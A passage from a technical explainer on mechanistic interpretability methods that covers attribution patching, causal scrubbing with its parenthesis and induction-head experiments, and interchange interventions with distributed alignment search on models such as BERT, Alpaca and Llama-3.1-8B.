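where the gradient is the rate at which the output changes with the activation. Two forward runs and one backward run provide the estimates for every component at once. For a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, puts the saving at about 30,000-fold. The estimate works fairly well for a single head and badly for the whole residual stream, so he recommends it for finding candidates to test properly. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges and recovered known circuits better on average than earlier automatic methods had.

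*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares such methods on four kinds of task and four language models. One of its scores measures how far the behaviour of circuits of different sizes is from the full model's. The best possible score is 0, and random circuits score about 0.7. The best method on average was a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. On the indirect object task, it scored 0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.02 in Qwen-2.5, while exact patching of each edge scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did badly on Qwen-2.5 because it takes so much compute that they had to use fewer examples, and because testing edges separately may not predict what happens when many change together.

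A competition on the benchmark later that year drew eight methods from three teams in its circuit-finding track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from averaging several methods and from discarding edges that help on some samples and hurt on others. Patching edges is limited because many paths share each edge, so another entry, *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), followed the change along one complete path at a time. It scored 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2 small but a worse 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, probably because Qwen-2.5's larger number of layers created too many paths to search.

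Methods from 2026 search for components that matter jointly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a program to choose sets of heads to corrupt, and tested it on models with up to eight billion parameters. The program was better than attribution methods at finding circuits whose removal damages the intended task more than other tasks. *MechRL* (2026) trained a single program to prune GPT-2 small for twelve behaviours, and that program also found a faithful circuit for a behaviour it wasn't trained on.

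Removing a circuit found by automatic search can also damage other tasks. When Li and Subramani used the averaged-gradient method to find circuits of whole heads and MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Two search methods also produced different circuits for the same task, with only 23% of the components in either circuit appearing in both. A circuit can therefore be necessary for a task and still reveal little about how the model performs it. Humans still do most of the work of explaining what the components do, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents that attempt it.

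## How does causal scrubbing test a whole explanation at once?

Causal scrubbing tests both which paths a behaviour depends on and what information travels along them, whereas path patching can show only the first. The experimenter states which parts of a network matter and what each of them represents. An algorithm then replaces every activation that could change without affecting the behaviour if the explanation is right. It makes all the replacements in the same run, so the whole explanation gets a single score. Redwood Research developed the method because researchers had been inventing a new test for each explanation and relying on their own judgement to interpret the results.

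### The parts of a hypothesis

The behaviour under test is the average value of some function *f* over a dataset. Usually *f* is the network's loss, so the dataset includes the correct labels, and the graph includes the steps that compute the loss. A hypothesis then has three parts:

- *G* is a computational graph that computes *f*.
- *I*, the interpretation, is a simpler graph whose nodes compute features that people can understand, such as "the first number is greater than 3".
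- *c* is a map from each node of *I* to the node of *G* that represents it.

The map sends each node of *I* to a different node of *G*, the input to the input and the output to the output. Wherever *I* has an edge, *G* must have an edge between the corresponding nodes. As before, nodes of *G* outside the map are unimportant.

The map may pair the feature "the first number is greater than 3" with a component A, but it does not specify which activations of A mean yes and which mean no. The test doesn't need this information because it only groups inputs by the feature's value and checks whether A's activations are interchangeable within each group. This is a weaker condition than A representing the feature, and Redwood Research concedes that some wrong hypotheses satisfy it.

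### Rewriting the graph

A network's own graph, *G*, often has no node for what a hypothesis describes. The experimenter may therefore replace *G* with any graph that gives the same output on every input in the dataset. For example, the experimenter can copy a node that two later components use in different ways and treat the copies separately, or merge several components that together compute one feature.

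A more powerful rewrite tests a formula for what a component computes. Let *a* be the component's activation on an input and φ the value that the formula predicts. Then

*a* = φ + (*a* − φ),

and the experimenter can treat φ as important and the error term, *a* − φ, as unimportant. If the formula captures everything the network uses, swapping in the error term from another input does little harm. This is especially useful for quantities that vary continuously. Without a rewrite, the algorithm swaps activations only between inputs on which the feature has exactly the same value, even if a nearly equal value would do.

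Free rewriting also permits useless hypotheses, such as one that replaces the whole network with a table of its answers, leaving no internal mechanism to test. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft of Redwood's work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call free rewriting one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach. They would like a critic to be able to add details to someone else's hypothesis and see whether the score changes, but there may be no way to combine two hypotheses that rewrite the graph in incompatible ways.

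### How the algorithm chooses replacements

Redwood's example is a network that receives three numbers and has to match a label. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, component B checks whether the second does, and component D checks whether at least one of them does. Component C also feeds D but is assumed to be unimportant.

The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have the label True. The first number exceeds 3 in both, so A's activation on one input can replace its activation on the other. D's activations are also interchangeable, because the OR is true for both inputs. B's activations are not interchangeable, because the second number exceeds 3 only in the first input.

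The algorithm starts by drawing a random reference input, which supplies the label. It then works backwards from the output. At each node, it looks at the components that feed the node and treats them in one of two ways:

- For an important component, it draws a random input that has the same value of the component's feature as the current reference. The new input becomes the reference for that component, and the algorithm repeats the procedure one step further back.
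- For an unimportant component, it draws any input at random and uses the component's activation on that input. All the unimportant components that feed the same node share one random input.

The table shows one possible run with (5, 6, 7) as the reference input. The draws after (8, 0, 4) are made up for illustration.

| Part of the network | Condition on the draw | Draw |
|---|---|---|
| D | The OR is true, as for (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) |
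| First number into A | Greater than 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (4, 1, 9) |
| Other numbers into A | None | (0, 9, 5) |
| Second number into B | Not greater than 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (2, 3, 6) |
| Other numbers into B | None | (7, 2, 8) |
| C | None | (1, 7, 2) |

A therefore runs on (4, 9, 5), B on (7, 3, 8) and C on (1, 7, 2). D combines their activations, and the loss compares the network's output with the label of (5, 6, 7). If the hypothesis is right, A's activation means yes, B's means no, and the output is still True. B's activation would have meant yes on the original reference input, but one yes is enough to make the OR true. The network never runs on (5, 6, 7) or (8, 0, 4), which only set conditions for later draws.

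Now suppose the hypothesis is wrong, and A really checks whether the larger of the first two numbers exceeds 3. When the label is False, the algorithm gives A a first number of 3 or less and a random second number. If the second number is 9, for example, A's activation means yes and the network wrongly outputs True. With numbers drawn at random from 0 to 9, this error occurs in 60% of the runs whose label is False, and overall accuracy falls from 100% to 90.4%. These errors count against the explanation, because the intact network computes the intended function perfectly.

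The conditions can also be too narrow for the dataset. Redwood's example is a hypothesis that requires another passage with the same first name at three particular positions and the same surname after each. Web text probably contains no other passage like this, so there is nothing to swap in and the hypothesis goes untested.

All of these replacements should preserve the behaviour, whereas interchange interventions, the subject of the next section, also include swaps that should change it.

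### Separate paths and running time

In the example, A and B both read the first number, but only A requires a particular kind of first number. A single copy of the input could not meet A's condition and still be completely random for B. Causal scrubbing therefore uses treeification, as path patching does, to give A and B separate copies. A single run of causal scrubbing can use many different inputs, whereas path patching uses two.

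Unimportant components that feed the same node share an input because the result would otherwise depend on how the experimenter drew the graph. For example, one person might draw an attention layer as a single node and another as one node per head. If every node had its own random input, the two drawings of the same network would produce different tests.

The algorithm visits each important node once for every path from that node to the output, though it doesn't build the whole tree. Suppose each layer of an interpretation has two nodes, and each reads both nodes in the layer before. The number of paths doubles with every layer and passes a million after 20 layers. A reply below Redwood Research's post confirms that the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, and mentions several efforts to fix this. A developer of ACDC, the automatic search algorithm described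 above, adds that causal scrubbing is slow because graphs have many paths, and ACDC is slow because they have many edges.

### What the maximum-entropy theorem adds

Chan and colleagues prove that, across the inputs the algorithm draws, each node of the interpretation receives each combination of feature values as often as it would in ordinary runs. In the example, the OR receives "yes" from A and "no" from B as often as inputs like (8, 0, 4) occur in the dataset.

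The algorithm's way of choosing inputs also has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most random, of all the ways that have this property. It preserves the relationships between features that the interpretation uses and breaks every other connection between the inputs on different paths. Unimportant nodes fit the same rule if each counts as a feature with only one possible value, which all inputs share.

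Once the experimenter has fixed the hypothesis, including how to rewrite the graph, there is exactly one causal scrubbing test to run, so the experimenter cannot make it easier by choosing convenient swaps. However, the most random replacements are not always the most damaging. Breaking a connection sometimes improves a network's performance, which is one way a false explanation can pass.

### Loss recovered

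The usual score compares three average losses:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (shuffled loss − original loss).

The scrubbed loss is the loss after all the replacements. The shuffled loss is the intact network's loss when its outputs are matched with randomly shuffled labels, which corresponds to the hypothesis that the output is unrelated to the label. A score of 100% means the replacements left the average loss unchanged, and 0% means they raised it as much as shuffling the labels did. Scores can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage means little as a fraction and use it only to compare hypotheses.

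Like the faithfulness score for the indirect-object circuit, loss recovered compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel. *Interpretability As A Science*, an essay on testing explanations statistically, gives the case of two examples with losses of 0.4 and −0.2. If an intervention changes these to −2.9 and 3.1, the total is still 0.2, although the model behaves very differently on both. The essay recommends squaring the change on each example before adding. Chan and colleagues had considered comparing the full distribution of losses rather than the average, but decided against it because a hypothesis would then have to explain noise as well, and even a network with random parameters, which does nothing interesting, would need a detailed explanation.

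### The parenthesis checker

Redwood's researchers first applied the method to a small transformer they had already studied by other means. It has three layers with two attention heads each, and it classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A sequence is balanced if every open parenthesis has a matching closed one after it. On randomly generated sequences, the model was right 99.99% of the time, with a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling the labels raised the loss to 4.30.

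One can solve this task by reading the sequence from right to left and counting up for each ")" and down for each "(". The sequence is balanced if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. The researchers believed that the transformer does something similar with proportions:

1. At each position, a head in the first layer (the "proportion head") computes what share of the parentheses from there to the end are open.
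2. MLP layers turn these shares into yes-or-no results. The share for the whole sequence should be exactly half, and no share should be more than half.
3. Two later heads (the "count heads") pass on whether the whole sequence has equal numbers of open and closed parentheses.
4. A head in the last layer (the "depth head") passes on whether every position satisfied the limit of one half.

The simplest hypothesis covers only steps 3 and 4. Each run uses a reference sequence for the label and four other sequences. Each count head runs on its own sequence, which gives the same result as the reference on the equal-numbers test. The depth head runs on a sequence that gives the same result as the reference on the depth test, and everything else runs on a random sequence.

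| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The count heads test for equal numbers, and the depth head tests the depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The count heads also test whether the first parenthesis is open | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As in the row above, and the count heads get this information from the first parenthesis and the proportion head | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| As in the 93% row, and the depth head combines separate tests at each position | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
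| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The transformer checks whether a sequence starts with an open parenthesis, even though this seems redundant because a sequence that starts with ")" always fails one of the other tests. Under the simplest hypothesis, the causal scrubbing algorithm could give a count head the sequence ")(()" when the reference was balanced, since both have equal numbers of open and close parentheses. The head then signalled "unbalanced". Adding the extra check to the hypothesis ruled out these swaps and halved the loss on balanced sequences, from 1.31 to 0.65. Chan and colleagues note that the original score of 88% gave no obvious sign that anything was missing.

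The claim about the proportion head has weaker support than you might expect from its score. The score was 88% when the swaps respected the claim, and 84% when the researchers swapped in the head's output from a completely random sequence. They consider the difference significant, but it is only four points. They also tested a formula in which the head's output points in one direction when most of the remaining parentheses are open and in nearly the opposite direction when most are closed. The score stayed at 88% when they treated any deviation from this formula as unimportant.

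For the depth head, the algorithm draws a separate sequence for each position. The head signals "unbalanced" if it detects a problem at any position, so one unsuitable draw out of about 40 can change the answer. The first version of this claim scored only 77%. It described the proportion head as attending only to the current and later positions, but the head also attends somewhat to earlier ones. Correcting for that raised the score to 84%.

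### Induction heads

The second experiment used a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. Two heads in the second layer are induction heads. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests where these heads get their queries, keys and values. The test data is web text that ends in tokens after which induction often helps.

The scores in this experiment use a different zero point from those on the parenthesis checker, so a score of 35% here is not comparable with 35% there. When the induction heads ran on another passage, the model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213, and each score is the share of this 0.053 increase that a hypothesis removes. Most of the hypotheses specify only which paths matter, not which features, and the unimportant paths all receive the same other passage, much as in path patching.

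| Hypothesis about what the induction heads use | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account: queries and values come straight from the tokens, and keys come from the previous-token head | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, but it does not matter how their attention varies between passages | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
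| Attention does matter in the previous-token head and in three heads that look for copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For queries, those three heads act as if they attended only to the current token; for keys, attention again does not matter | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| For keys, it matters only whether the previous-token head is in a typical or an unusual context | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

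The three columns before the last show the result of restricting only the query, key or value. The simple account does fairly well on values but leaves out almost half of the effect for queries. When the researchers described the experiment to some of the people who wrote an earlier paper on induction heads, those people predicted the simple account's score roughly correctly, so they evidently did not regard the account as complete.

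The researchers accepted a drop from 91% to 86% in order to explain more about four heads. The hypothesis that scored 91% left these heads alone, so it explained little about them. Three of them attend to every earlier copy of the current token. In the first layer, each copy has the same vector, so attending to an earlier "Democratic" gives the same result as attending to the current one. The researchers therefore split each of these heads' output into two parts, the output it would have if the head attended only to the current token and an error term, and resampled the error term. The score for queries fell by only one point, which supports their account of these heads.

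Only in the last row do the swaps depend on a feature. The previous-token head sometimes attends to other tokens, for instance after a quotation mark or "a", or when the current token is a full stop or "to". The researchers used a short list of such cases to sort positions into typical and unusual, and swapped the head's attention only between positions of the same kind. They say this rule is clearly somewhat wrong, because different unusual cases lead to different behaviour, but using it still recovered three more points.

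### Why more specific explanations score lower

A more specific explanation permits more replacements. If the hypothesis is only that a head tests for balanced depth, the head runs on one whole sequence, and anything else it normally uses from that sequence stays intact. If the hypothesis also includes how the head performs the test, the algorithm draws separate inputs for the separate steps and removes everything outside the hypothesis. Testing the full hypothesis about the parenthesis checker combined up to 51 different inputs in one run. Small mistakes at each step then add up. The detailed claims about the count heads and the depth head gave losses of 0.53 and 0.68 when tested separately and 1.22 when tested together, almost exactly the sum.

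At the other extreme, a hypothesis can have a single node, "the sequence is balanced", mapped to the output of the whole network. It permits swaps only between outputs for sequences with the same label, so it scores 100% without explaining how the network produces its output. Scores are therefore most informative for comparing hypotheses of similar detail on the same data. Even then, a more detailed hypothesis sometimes scores higher. Splitting the depth head's input into several independently drawn terms raised the score from 77% to 84%, an increase that Chan and colleagues consider unjustified.

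### The dispute over the scores

A score of 72% on the parenthesis task is worse than a program that ignores its input could achieve. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a program that always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, equivalent to 87% loss recovered. The claims about the depth head also score below this, at 84%. A very confident model makes these scores higher by inflating the shuffled loss, and model confidence also raises the proportion explained in path patching.

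The researchers acknowledged the problem after publication and said they should have included the comparison. They still think the result is meaningful because confident mistakes also inflate the scrubbed loss. They expect that just adjusting the scrubbed model's confidence would make it much better than a constant guess. The accuracy figures partly support them. The scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right about 74% of the time. The hypothesis therefore captures some of what the network does, though much less than 72% might suggest.

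Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, wrote a few months after the work that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but he did not know whether "numbers like 20% and 50%", which are lower than most of the published ones, meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions. He proposed using the score to search for explanations and then judging them by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or telling apart two mechanisms that it might be using. Telling apart mechanisms is the task that matters for determining whether a network is right for the intended reason.

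In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the score by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But he thought the work's main contribution was its negative results, which helped persuade Redwood to abandon interpretability research a few months later. He was glad of that decision and wished the group had never started such research. He believed that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and he doubted that anyone would. He would rather researchers judged methods that use a model's internals by their results on practical tasks.

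He also concluded that the elaborate algorithm had been necessary. Giving a whole explanation a single score requires making all the replacements together, because an explanation can do well on each separate test and still fail the combined one. In the induction experiment, the simple account scored 51%, 79% and 90% on the separate tests but 35% on the combined test.

Others are less pessimistic. One commenter, replying to the review below Redwood Research's article, reported decent success on many very small models. The commenter tested published explanations of networks that do modular arithmetic and found that they held up quite well. Two other researchers used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a pair of public interpretability challenges. These cases show that a correct explanation can score well, at least when the network is small and its task is exact, but not that anyone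 can find such explanations for large language models.

Another commenter likes the method but worries that it is too strict about what counts as a genuine circuit. A circuit may produce most of a network's behavior while many other components make small contributions, and scrubbing all of those at once could give a low score to a description that is still useful. Whether that is too strict depends on the purpose. A partial description may be enough to find the main components, but it is weak evidence that the network will behave well on unfamiliar inputs, because the omitted part might determine its behavior there.

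*Interpretability As A Science* argues that the underlying problem is relying on a single score with nothing to compare it to. It proposes calculating the same score for many rival hypotheses, such as other functions that a component might compute or other components that might compute the same function. An explanation has good support if it scores far better than most of its rivals. The choice of rivals matters, since a head that looks important compared with random heads may be unremarkable among heads of its kind. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to published circuits. For two of them, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

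### Later use

Shlegeris observed that few people had built on causal scrubbing. He suggested three reasons: it is moderately annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and researchers in the field give little attention to checking whether their explanations are faithful. The second reason gives researchers an incentive to choose an easier test, so low adoption is poor evidence against the method.

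A more recent paper, *ScrubID identifiability aware auditing for mechanistic interpretability*, describes a tool that checks whether several different circuits explain a behaviour equally well. The tool supports causal scrubbing, activation patching and path patching, but all of its reported numbers come from activation patching.

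## How do interchange interventions test whether a network follows a given algorithm?

An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the network and in an algorithm that the network might be following, then compares the two outputs. The swap may change the answer, whereas causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave it unchanged. When the answer changes, the algorithm gives the exact new answer that the network should produce.

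### Causal abstraction

The test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple model correctly describes a more complicated system. Here the simple model is the algorithm, a small computational graph whose nodes are variables with a clear meaning. Let τ be a translation from the network's activations to the values of those variables. If an experimenter sets some of the activations by hand, there are two ways to work out the effect on the algorithm's variables:

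- Change the network, let it run, and translate the result.
- Translate the input and the change first, then run the algorithm with the translated change.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both ways give the same result for every input *x* and every change *i*:

τ(network run on *x* with change *i*) = algorithm run on τ(*x*) with change τ(*i*).

Nobody can check this in full for a large network, because "every change" includes activations that no input produces, and researchers rarely know τ for the intermediate activations. Interchange interventions avoid both problems by taking the new values from a source input. The network's activation on that input must correspond to the variable's value on the same input, so the experimenter can make matching changes without knowing τ. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that restricting changes to values that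 actually arise may be more natural for neural networks.

The experimenter then compares only the outputs, because comparing intermediate values would require τ again. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2023), in a post comparing several such tests, point out that requiring only the outputs to match is a strictly weaker condition than causal abstraction.

### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the test with a network that correctly adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. One algorithm for this first computes *S* = *x* + *y* and then adds *z*. Suppose the experimenter thinks that component A carries *S*. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input, the test has four steps:

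1. Run the algorithm on the source input and record *S* = 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base input with *S* set to 9. The output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source input and save A's activation.
4. Run the network on the base input with A's activation replaced by the saved one, and check whether the output is 12.

One swap is not enough to show what A carries. In this example, every source number is 3 larger than the base number it replaces, so the output would also be 12 if A carried *x* + *z*. A different source input separates the two possibilities. The table assumes that the rest of the network supplies whatever A does not carry.

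| What A carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 14 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 15 |
| Only *x* | 9 | 9 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Even if every output matches across many source inputs, A may not hold the sum. It could hold *x* and *y* separately, with later layers adding them.

Interchange interventions distinguish information that a network uses from information that is merely present. Geiger and colleagues describe a network with three hidden units that hold *x* + *y*, *x* + *y* + *z* and *z*, where the output copies the middle unit. A probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a feature from activations, would find *x* + *y* in the first unit every time. But replacing that unit's value with its value from another input leaves the output unchanged, because the output depends only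 on the middle unit.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

accuracy = number of swaps with matching outputs ÷ number of swaps.

In principle the count covers every ordered pair of base and source inputs, but researchers usually sample pairs, so the score is an estimate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes statistical methods for evaluating claims based on such estimates.

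A network can be right on every input and still score below 100% on interchange interventions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small network that computes "*p* and *q*" for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two components, A = 0.45*p* + 0.05*q* and B = 0.05*p* + 0.5*q*, and outputs True when A + B is greater than 1. The hypothesis is that A carries *p* and B carries *q*.

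If the base input is (0, 1) and we swap in A's activation from (1, 0), the algorithm has *p* = 1 and *q* = 1 and outputs True, but the network's total is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs False. On the real input (1, 1), the total reaches 1.05 only because each component also picks up 0.05 from the other's input. Of the 32 possible swaps, 16 for each component, 26 give matching outputs, for an accuracy of 81.25%.

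That figure is less impressive than it looks, because only a quarter of the swaps should produce True, and a network that always answered False would therefore score 75%. As with loss recovered, interpreting the score requires knowing what a poor explanation would get.

The same scoring applies to the shape and background networks from the first section. If the algorithm is "output the shape" and A stands for the shape, swapping A should make the network output the source input's shape. The shape network always does this, but the background network's output doesn't depend on A, so it matches only half the time, by chance, even though both networks have perfect training accuracy.

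*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises the score for using only the algorithm's output and ignoring its variables and causal graph. If the algorithm has a single intermediate variable, 100% accuracy over all input pairs does prove that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Jenner and colleagues note that this proof does not extend to algorithms with several intermediate variables.

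### First experiments on language

The early experiments used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, studied BERT, an early language model from Google, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. If a man is in a taxi, he is in a car. Negation reverses the direction, so people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The algorithm records which of the two words is more general in its one intermediate variable, and reverses the result if the sentences contain "not".

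The researchers tried 36 places in BERT where this variable might be, chose the most promising, and made about seven million swaps there, one for every pair of examples. They looked for subsets of examples in which every swap agreed with the algorithm. The four largest they found contained 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 examples would be less than one hundred-millionth, so the match is not a coincidence. But seven million pairs come from roughly 2,600 examples, so the largest subset covers less than 4% of the examples. Larger subsets may exist, since the search was not exhaustive and covered only one location.

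Geiger, Lu and colleagues then used harder sentences containing words such as "every", "some" and "no". BERT was right on 88.5% of the test examples, and an LSTM, an older type of network, was right on 46.3%. The algorithm for this task determines how matching phrases in the two sentences relate, then combines those relations step by step. The researchers took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and swapped activations between all one million ordered pairs. For almost every variable in the algorithm, BERT followed the algorithm on a sizeable subset of examples, while the LSTM's subsets were much smaller. Probes found the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location tested in BERT, but the swaps showed that the network used it at only a few.

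Reporting the largest subset that passes is a weak test because the researchers select the examples by their success. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses the idea for diagnosis. It sorts inputs into groups within which activations can be swapped consistently, then trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. This could show which inputs an explanation holds for, which a single average hides.

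### Searching for a subspace

Before testing a variable, the experimenter has to decide which part of the network represents it. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, the method's developers call the number of possible choices astronomically large. A variable may also be spread over several neurons that carry other variables.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with another network that computes "*p* and *q*". Its two neurons hold

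H₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q* and H₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*,

and it outputs True when H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1.8. The neurons contain the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Suppose H₁ stands for *p*, the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). After the swap the algorithm gives True, but the network has 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and gives False. The experimenter would conclude that the network does not follow the algorithm.

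Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees reverses that conclusion. In the rotated coordinates, the two numbers are exactly *p* and *q*. Swapping the first number and rotating forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the network outputs True, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also matches the algorithm.

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. If *h* is a vector of activations, the swap replaces the base vector with

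*h*(new) = *h*(base) + *RR*ᵀ(*h*(source) − *h*(base)).

The columns of *R* are perpendicular unit vectors, and multiplying a vector by *RR*ᵀ keeps only the part that lies in their span. The new vector therefore takes its component in this subspace from the source input and everything else from the base input. Gradient descent adjusts *R* so that the outputs after swapping match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's parameters stay fixed.

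The researchers tested this on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first pair and the last pair are both matching or both mismatched, written (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*). The algorithm's two intermediate variables are the answers to "*w* = *x*" and "*y* = *z*". A search over groups of individual neurons reached an accuracy of 0.60, where 0.50 is chance, but distributed alignment search reached 1.00. The researchers then searched inside the subspace for "*w* = *x*" to see whether it stored the identity of *w*. That search scored 0.51, which showed that the network had kept the result of the comparison but not the identities of the objects.

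BERT also scored 1.00 on the task about more general and more specific words, which means it agreed with the algorithm on every swap. But this time the second search recovered the identities of the words themselves from the subspace for "the first word entails the second", with an accuracy of up to 0.98. BERT was still holding both words separately, like a component that holds *x* and *y* without adding them, so the algorithm was wrong about what BERT had computed by that point.

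### Large language models

The original search needs the number of dimensions to be set in advance. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had the search learn that number, and applied the method to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model. Each prompt asked whether a price lay between two limits. The researchers compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly.

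| What the algorithm computes on the way | Best accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single unit | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

Alpaca itself was right 85% of the time, which roughly caps the scores, although a swap sometimes corrects a mistake. The results clearly favour separate checks against the limits. All four algorithms give the same answer to every question, so if Alpaca made no mistakes, no test of its outputs could have distinguished them. For the same reason, the result distinguishes four ways of computing the intended function but does not show whether Alpaca learned a shortcut function instead.

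A flexible search can find a subspace that works by chance, so Wu and colleagues tested whether theirs still worked on new prompts. They fitted a rotation using the limits $5.49 and $8.49, and it scored 0.94 with those limits and 0.95 with $2.51 and $5.51. For the two-limit algorithm, adding irrelevant text before the question or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No" lowered the score only to 0.83. They warn that a failed search proves little, because the network may encode the variable in a way that no rotation can isolate, or may follow an untested algorithm.

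In a more recent experiment, reported in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month comes six months after August. The results contradicted the natural guess that the model counts around a circle of months, as on a clock face. That guess was plausible because the model represents the months as points around a circle, and small transformers trained on modular addition use similar representations.

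Distributed alignment search first showed where the calculation happens. Swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swaps of the starting month and of the number of months to add succeeded more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for starting-month swaps fell by about 80 percentage points and swaps of the final answer began to work, so the layer evidently combines the two inputs.

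To find out how the model answers month questions, the researchers swapped activations between these questions and ordinary sums. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer February to a month question, about as reliably as it answers month questions normally. Activations from "six months after August" made it complete a sum with 14. In these sums, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but their activations produced different numbers in the addition prompts. The model therefore adds the numbers in the ordinary way, then converts the result to a month, such as 14 to February.

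This also helps explain the model's mistakes. For steps of up to a year, it answered 82% of month questions correctly, and most of the errors occurred when the answer passed the end of the year. When it got a month question wrong, the swaps still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. For example, given "twenty months after October", it often computed the sum, 30, but could not convert it into a month. A user who knows the algorithm can tell which answers to distrust.

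### Training a network to follow an algorithm

An experimenter who can retrain the network can train it to match the algorithm instead of searching for a match. Interchange intervention training makes swaps during training and uses the algorithm's output after each swap as the correct answer. The training signal passes back through both the base run and the source run, so the network learns both to put the right information in the chosen place and to use it. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss on these swaps is zero for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In the first "*p* and *q*" example, one training step raised accuracy from 81.25% to 100%.

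Their main test used images made of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer: 0 to 3 means the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The training images left out certain digits in certain positions, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right. The table gives percentages.

| Training method | Correct, training images | Correct, test images | Interchange accuracy, training images | Interchange accuracy, test images |
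|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Swaps within the same position | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
| Swaps across positions too | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| Standard, plus images with exchanged quarters | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |

Standard training produced a shortcut function that was nearly perfect on the training images and always wrong on the test images. The network in the second row agreed with the algorithm on 99.47% of swaps between training images but still failed on almost every test image, which shows that high interchange accuracy on training images doesn't guarantee generalisation. No training image has a 1 at the top right, so swapping top-right activations between training images can never put one there. Swaps across positions can, for example by moving the activation for a 1 from the bottom left to the top right, and these swaps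 made the network generalise.

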